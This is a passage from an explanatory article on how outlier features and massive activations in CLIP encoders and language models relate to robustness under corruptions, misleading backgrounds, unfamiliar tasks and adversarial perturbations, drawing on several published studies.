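The twins will probably be about equally robust. Nguyen and colleagues cite an evaluation of several hundred models in which changing the architecture, training algorithm or amount of data mostly left effective robustness unchanged, while changing the kind of pretraining data could improve it. Outlier features, however, depend strongly on the architecture and optimiser, at least in language models. If both patterns hold for CLIP, one can remove most of the outlier features without losing the robustness.

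## Does the link hold for other kinds of shift and for language models?

Crabbé and colleagues tested robustness only on five ImageNet shifts and left other kinds of shift to future research. Other researchers have since tested CLIP on several of these. They measured accuracy and did not look for outlier features, but Crabbé and colleagues had already published the activation kurtosis of many of the same encoders, so we can compare the two sets of results.

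### Corrupted and stylised images

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's CLIP models with standard ImageNet models on synthetic shifts. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five strengths each. Stylized ImageNet repaints photographs in the style of other pictures, which changes their textures but keeps their outlines.

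The table gives accuracy ratios, the share of its ImageNet accuracy that a model keeps. The natural-shift columns use accuracies from Crabbé and colleagues, and the other columns use accuracies from Wang, Jia and colleagues. "Labels" means a model trained on ImageNet labels.

| Backbone | Kurtosis of OpenAI's CLIP | Natural shifts: CLIP | Natural shifts: labels | Corruptions: CLIP | Corruptions: labels | Stylised: CLIP | Stylised: labels |
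|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.6 | 73% | 43% | 45% | 51% | 21% | 27% |
| ResNet-101 | 32.1 | 79% | 44% | 51% | 57% | 27% | 31% |
| ViT-B/32 | 74.6 | 79% | 47% | 64% | 65% | 27% | 39% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.0 | 88% | 51% | 64% | 71% | 38% | 43% |

These four encoders have the strongest outlier features in the CLIP comparison. They keep far more of their accuracy than the label-trained models on natural shifts, and slightly less on synthetic ones. The CLIP ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images is 26.7%, compared with 39.2% for the standard ResNet-50.

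The accuracy ratio puts less accurate models at a disadvantage, and CLIP scores 15 to 16 points lower on ImageNet. Wang, Jia and colleagues describe its effective robustness outside the natural shifts as comparable to that of standard models, so CLIP seems to have no advantage there. The ResNets are a safer comparison than the transformers, because the standard ViT-B/16 in this study scores 84.2% on ImageNet, four points above the one in the CLIP comparison, and probably had extra training data.

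CLIP models do clearly worse than standard ones on two other tests. ImageNet-P consists of short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame, and its main score measures how often the predicted class flips between frames (lower is better). The CLIP ResNet-50 scores 113.7, compared with 57.9 for the standard one, and the CLIP ViT-B/16 scores 64.9, compared with 33.2. In the other test, Wang, Jia and colleagues wrote the name of a wrong class in eight places on every ImageNet validation image. The standard ResNet-50 classified 68.7% of these images correctly, and the CLIP ResNet-50 classified 22.6% correctly.

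Training data may explain the difference between natural and synthetic shifts. Pictures from the web include sketches, toys and paintings but presumably few photographs with computer-generated noise. Wang, Jia and colleagues looked for an effect of training data by removing test images that closely resembled pictures in YFCC100M, a public collection they treat as part of CLIP's training data. CLIP's accuracy then fell on ImageNet-V2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet. They infer that CLIP owes some of its robustness to having seen similar images. The evidence is only suggestive, since photographs that resemble many others on the web may simply be easier to classify.

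### Unfamiliar tasks

Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, adapted CLIP to new tasks by training only a new linear head on top of OpenAI's ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 encoders. Full fine-tuning brings kurtosis close to 3, but this method leaves the encoder's activations unchanged, so any outlier features remain. Nobody has measured the encoders' kurtosis on the new images, where it may differ from the ImageNet values.

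One task used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with random noise added at ten strengths. On clean digits, the CLIP ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the digits were about equally accurate. At the mildest noise level, with a standard deviation of 0.08 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the network trained from scratch was ahead by more than 40 percentage points. ViT-B/32 showed a similar but somewhat weaker pattern.

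With rotation, by contrast, CLIP was slightly worse than the networks trained from scratch when the digits were turned a little, and much better when they were turned a lot. Li and colleagues suggest that noise is very rare in both CLIP's training data and ImageNet, while rotation is more common. This fits their finding that encoders pretrained on ImageNet labels were also brittle under noise.

The researchers also used photographs of 15 ImageNet bird classes, with added noise or reduced resolution. On these images, the encoders pretrained on ImageNet labels were generally more robust than CLIP, and their lead grew as the shift got stronger.

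### Misleading backgrounds

A spurious cue, such as snow in pictures of polar bears, tends to accompany the right answer in the training data without being part of it. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test set called CounterAnimal to measure how much CLIP relies on such cues. They collected animal photographs from the nature-observation site iNaturalist, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and tested a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M on them. For each animal, they kept the backgrounds on which this model was most and least accurate, provided the difference was above 5 percentage points. CounterAnimal covers 45 animals, with 7,174 photographs on easy backgrounds and 5,926 on hard ones. The model used to select the backgrounds recognises 98% of polar bears on snow and 71% on grass.

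The table shows the ViT-B/16 models, with the kurtosis that Crabbé and colleagues found for encoders of the same design and training data.

| ViT-B/16 trained on | Kurtosis | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's data | 81.0 | 73.1% | 56.6% | 77% |
| LAION-2B | 25.2 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 73% |
| LAION-400M | 10.9 | 73.1% | 52.2% | 71% |
| ImageNet labels | 4.2 | 85.0% | 75.0% | 88% |

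The supervised model, which has no outlier features, loses the least. Among the three CLIP models, those with higher kurtosis lose less, but three models are too few to draw a conclusion from.

CounterAnimal was deliberately built from backgrounds that confuse one CLIP model, just as ImageNet-A was built from photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. A test set built from one model family's mistakes tends to make the other family look more robust. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2023) used a more neutral test, ImageNet validation images with unusual backgrounds, and found that CLIP and other models were about equally robust. It also found that models trained on OpenAI's data were more robust to background than those trained on LAION, which agrees with the order in the table.

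Some CLIP models do well even on CounterAnimal. A ViT-L/14 trained on the filtered dataset DataComp keeps 89% of its accuracy on the hard backgrounds, about as much as the supervised ViT-L/16 (87%). Wang, Lin and colleagues found that larger encoders and cleaner data reduced the drop in accuracy, but more data of the same kind didn't reliably reduce it.

### Adversarial changes and linear regions

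Adversarial robustness is resistance to small input changes that an attacker has computed to make the model fail. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (November 2026), Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues connect it to massive activations. They name the CLIP comparison by Crabbé and colleagues as the closest earlier work but note that that comparison concerns a different kind of robustness.

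Their argument starts from the geometry of networks with ReLU neurons. Such a neuron computes w · x + b, where x is the layer's input, w the neuron's weights and b its bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The inputs for which w · x + b = 0 form a flat boundary, and crossing it switches the neuron on or off. Together, the boundaries of all the neurons divide the network's input space into linear regions. Within a region no neuron switches, so the whole network computes Ax + c, where x is now the network's input and A and c are fixed for that region.

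Local complexity measures how densely these boundaries are packed around a given input. Humayun and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and Fahradyan and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Choose 12 perpendicular directions and mark the 24 points that lie a small distance from the input, on either side along each direction. The distance is 0.005 for most of the networks.
2. Pass all 24 points through the network layer by layer.
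3. In each layer, count the neurons whose boundary separates some of the points from the others.
4. Add up the counts over all layers.

When the total is high, a tiny change to the input can switch many neurons, while an input with a low total sits well inside a large region.

### Proposition 3.1 and its two assumptions

The distance from a vector x to the boundary of a neuron with weights w and bias b is |w · x + b| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. A very large entry in x can make this distance large. For example, if a neuron has weights (0.6, 0.8) and bias −1, the vector (100, 0.5) gives 60 + 0.4 − 1 = 59.4. The weights have length 1, so the vector is 59.4 from the boundary. Setting its first entry to zero changes the result to −0.6, which switches the neuron off and leaves the vector only 0.6 from the boundary.

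Proposition 3.1 makes this general. Let xₖ be the massive activation, and let x₋ₖ be the same vector with that entry set to zero (likewise w₋ₖ for the weights). For some number η between 0 and 1, the proposition assumes that

- the massive activation dominates the vector: ‖x₋ₖ‖ < η |xₖ|
- every neuron i in the layer gives enough weight to that coordinate: |wᵢ,ₖ| > η ‖wᵢ,₋ₖ‖

Then x is more than a distance δ from every boundary in the layer whenever

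|xₖ| > maxᵢ (δ‖wᵢ‖ + |bᵢ|) / (|wᵢ,ₖ| − η‖wᵢ,₋ₖ‖)

The result follows because the massive activation contributes |wᵢ,ₖ||xₖ| to the neuron's sum, and all the other entries together can cancel at most η‖wᵢ,₋ₖ‖|xₖ|. For the neuron above, with η = 0.1 and δ = 10, the threshold is 11 / 0.52 ≈ 21, so any first entry above about 21 keeps the vector more than 10 away from the boundary.

The second assumption is strong. A neuron with weights (0.01, 1) and bias −1 violates it, and the vector (100, 0.5) lies only 0.5 from that neuron's boundary despite its large first entry. In a layer 200 coordinates wide whose weights are all of similar size, any one weight is about 7% of the norm of the others. So η would have to be below 0.07, and the massive activation would have to be more than 14 times the norm of the rest of the vector. Real weights vary, and some are close to zero, so probably few trained layers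 satisfy the condition for every neuron. A weaker claim, that most neurons are far from switching, is more plausible and would be enough to lower local complexity.

Theorem 3.2 extends the guarantee to a whole network with residual connections. The required activation grows by a factor of 1 + α per layer, where α is the largest norm of any weight matrix (a matrix's norm is the most it can stretch a vector). With α = 1 and 12 layers, the required activation is 2,048 times as large in the last layer as in the first.

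### Massive activations and robustness during training

Humayun and colleagues found that networks often become adversarially robust only long after their accuracy on ordinary test data has levelled off, which they call delayed robustness. During training, local complexity falls, rises, then falls again. Robustness appears during the second fall, as the boundaries move away from the data.

Fahradyan and colleagues repeated such training runs and also recorded the sum of the three largest activations, averaged over layers or tokens where needed. They trained a small fully connected network with residual connections on MNIST, an 18-layer ResNet and a ViT Tiny on CIFAR-10, a ViT Small on Imagenette (ten classes from ImageNet), and a small GPT language model on the works of Shakespeare. They tested robustness with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, which makes it less likely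 that a network looks robust only because one attack failed.

In every case the largest activations grew as local complexity fell and adversarial accuracy rose. But the attacks on the image transformers and the ResNet were very weak. Their radius was 0.0025, which is less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the radius limits the change to each pixel. Wang, Jia and colleagues allowed changes of eight steps.

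Quantities that change together during training may also be unrelated, as with the blended CLIP models whose kurtosis and robustness fell together. So the researchers set the few largest activations to zero in trained networks and compared the result with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations.

| Network | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged under attack | Local complexity |
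|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| ViT Tiny | Largest 4 | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| ViT Tiny | Random 4 | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| Small GPT | None | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| Small GPT | Largest 4 | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| Small GPT | Random 4 | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483 |
| Pythia 160M | Largest 6 | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,256 |
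| Pythia 160M | Random 6 | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,518 |

Removing the largest activations raises local complexity in all three networks, as the theory predicts, and makes their predictions much easier to change. Removing random entries has little effect.

### How strong is the evidence?

Zeroing massive activations gives better evidence for their link to local complexity than for their link to robustness, because it also reduces ordinary accuracy, from 63% to 26% in the small GPT. The researchers therefore counted predictions that stayed the same under attack, whether or not they were right. This only partly solves the problem. A network that has lost most of its accuracy may give several answers nearly equal scores, and tiny changes would then flip its predictions regardless of the geometry.

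The same difficulty arose in the language models of Sun and colleagues, where zeroing massive activations ruined performance but setting them to their averages did no harm. Fahradyan and colleagues don't report a test with averages. It would be worth running, because the theory predicts that replacing nearly constant activations with their averages should preserve both accuracy and robustness.

But we can also replace a constant activation with a fixed addition to each neuron's bias, as in the lion and tiger example. In a network without normalisation, this changes none of the linear regions or predictions, so the edited network would be exactly as robust without any massive activation. The geometry then depends on how far the neurons are from switching, and a massive activation is one way for training to keep them far from it. Fahradyan and colleagues say it is an open question why networks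 develop a few enormous values instead of many moderately large ones.

Unlike the fixed biases in LLaMA2, the large activations in the network trained on MNIST carry information about the class. They fall on the same coordinates for all images of one digit and on different coordinates for other digits.

The theory also leaves out attention and normalisation, and leaving out normalisation is a serious gap for transformers. If a layer rescales its input so that the average squared coordinate is 1, no coordinate can exceed the square root of the number of coordinates (about 14 for 200 coordinates). Apart from any learned rescaling, this limit on the neurons' input holds however large the raw activation grows. So the guarantee that a large enough activation always suffices doesn't carry over directly. The transformers in the experiments had normalisation and still became more robust, which the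 theory doesn't explain.

The ResNet had no batch normalisation, which standardises each channel over a batch of images, because Humayun and colleagues had found that batch normalisation undoes delayed robustness. Standard ResNets use it, so the result may not apply to them.

Low local complexity doesn't guarantee robustness either. Within a single region the output is Ax + c, and if A has large entries, a small change in x can alter the predicted class without leaving the region.

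CLIP shows that strong outlier features in the last layer don't make an encoder adversarially robust compared with other encoders. Wang, Jia and colleagues attacked OpenAI's models with a method that uses only the output probabilities and may change each pixel by up to 8/255. The CLIP ResNet-50 kept 30.5% accuracy, compared with 57.9% for the standard one, and the CLIP ViT-B/16 kept 42.8%, compared with 75.5%. Part of each gap comes from CLIP's lower accuracy on clean images, but CLIP also lost a larger share of its clean accuracy. When the attacker had full access to the network, both kinds of model fell to nearly zero, and when the attack was made using a different ImageNet network, the two ResNet-50s did about equally well. These results don't contradict Fahradyan and colleagues, who compare each network only with itself, at different points in training or with some entries removed.

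### Large activations from small datasets

Crabbé and colleagues suggested that outlier features come from training data that is large and diverse compared with the evaluation data. But the networks of Fahradyan and colleagues developed large activations on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, which are neither large nor diverse.

Most of the conflict arises because the two groups measured different things. Fahradyan and colleagues summed the three largest activations in the hidden layers, while Crabbé and colleagues computed the kurtosis of the one vector that goes to the classification head. A network can have huge values in its middle layers and none at the output, as DINOv2's ViT-L does. The networks were also trained differently. The smaller networks trained far beyond the point where test accuracy levels off, mostly without weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small), while the supervised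 ResNets in the CLIP comparison had an ordinary schedule of 90 passes through the training data.

Some conflict remains. In the MNIST network, the class-specific activations are still present at the entrance to the last layer, because each layer adds only non-negative numbers to its input and a large positive value can't shrink on the way to the output. These activations look very much like outlier features, in the place where Crabbé and colleagues would have looked for them, yet the network was trained only on handwritten digits. Their kurtosis is unknown, and a four-layer network trained on digits is far from an ImageNet encoder, but large and diverse data can't be necessary for outlier features in general. Such data may still explain the difference between the encoders in the CLIP comparison, which were trained in more usual ways.

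These results don't show whether the small networks handle natural shifts well, because nobody tested them on any. Taori and colleagues found almost no correlation between robustness to adversarial attacks and robustness on ImageNet-V2, so we can't infer one from the other.

### Language models

Pythia is a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training, so researchers can track how the activations change. In Pythia 1.4B, Fahradyan and colleagues found that the largest activations grew as local complexity fell and adversarial accuracy rose, and they report the same trend for other sizes. This trend appeared earlier in training than in the small networks, perhaps because Pythia was trained on much more data.

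The attack changes the vectors that represent the input tokens, and the score is the model's accuracy at predicting the next token. Real text can't change this way, since each token has one fixed vector and the altered vectors usually match no token. The test therefore differs from a shift to, say, medical or legal text. Even the intact Pythia 160M kept only 6.64% of its predictions under attack, so it is hard to call the model robust in any everyday sense.

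The activations in Pythia also occur at every token, unlike the massive activations in LLaMA2, which occur at only a few. If they fall on the same coordinates at each token, they are closer to outlier features as defined here.

There appears to be no published test of whether outlier features go with accuracy on shifted text. The nearest studies look at what the features do on ordinary tasks:

- *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) examined eight language models, all of which had outlier features. In five, the features favoured frequent tokens regardless of context. Removing the features made no difference to accuracy in two of the other three, OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, and lowered it in the third.
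- *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) found that outlier features present after pretraining were still there after fine-tuning, whatever the task. In GPT-2, two small Pythia models and the text model ALBERT, a simple threshold on a single outlier coordinate was enough to do a task almost as well as the full model.
- *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) tested how well models match sentences with the same meaning in different languages. It reports outlier features in the multilingual model mBERT, where an earlier study had found none.
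- Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, changed how evenly a language model spreads its variance over the coordinates during training. Less even models, which rely more on a few dominant coordinates, did better on most tasks.

These results suggest that outlier features would relate to robustness differently in language models than in CLIP. Fine-tuning CLIP removes outlier features along with part of the robustness, but these language models keep their outlier features after fine-tuning. If nearly every language model has outlier features, their presence can't distinguish robust models from fragile ones. Any useful signal would have to come from how large the features are or what they respond to.

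Some outlier features might even hurt under shift because they favor frequent tokens. This preference works like a constant coordinate that always adds a bonus to "lion". The bonus helps when new text uses the same common words as the training text, and skews predictions toward the wrong words when it doesn't. This is a guess, but it is easy to test by removing the features and comparing how much accuracy drops on familiar and unfamiliar text.

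Rudman and Eickhoff's training method would allow a stronger test, because it can make variance either more even or less even without changing the training data. One could train several versions of a model and evaluate each on familiar and shifted text. It would be difficult, though, to get versions that differ enough in robustness to test the link. Wang, Jia and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Miller and colleagues of question-answering models under natural shifts, which found little evidence that any of them had gained effective robustness.
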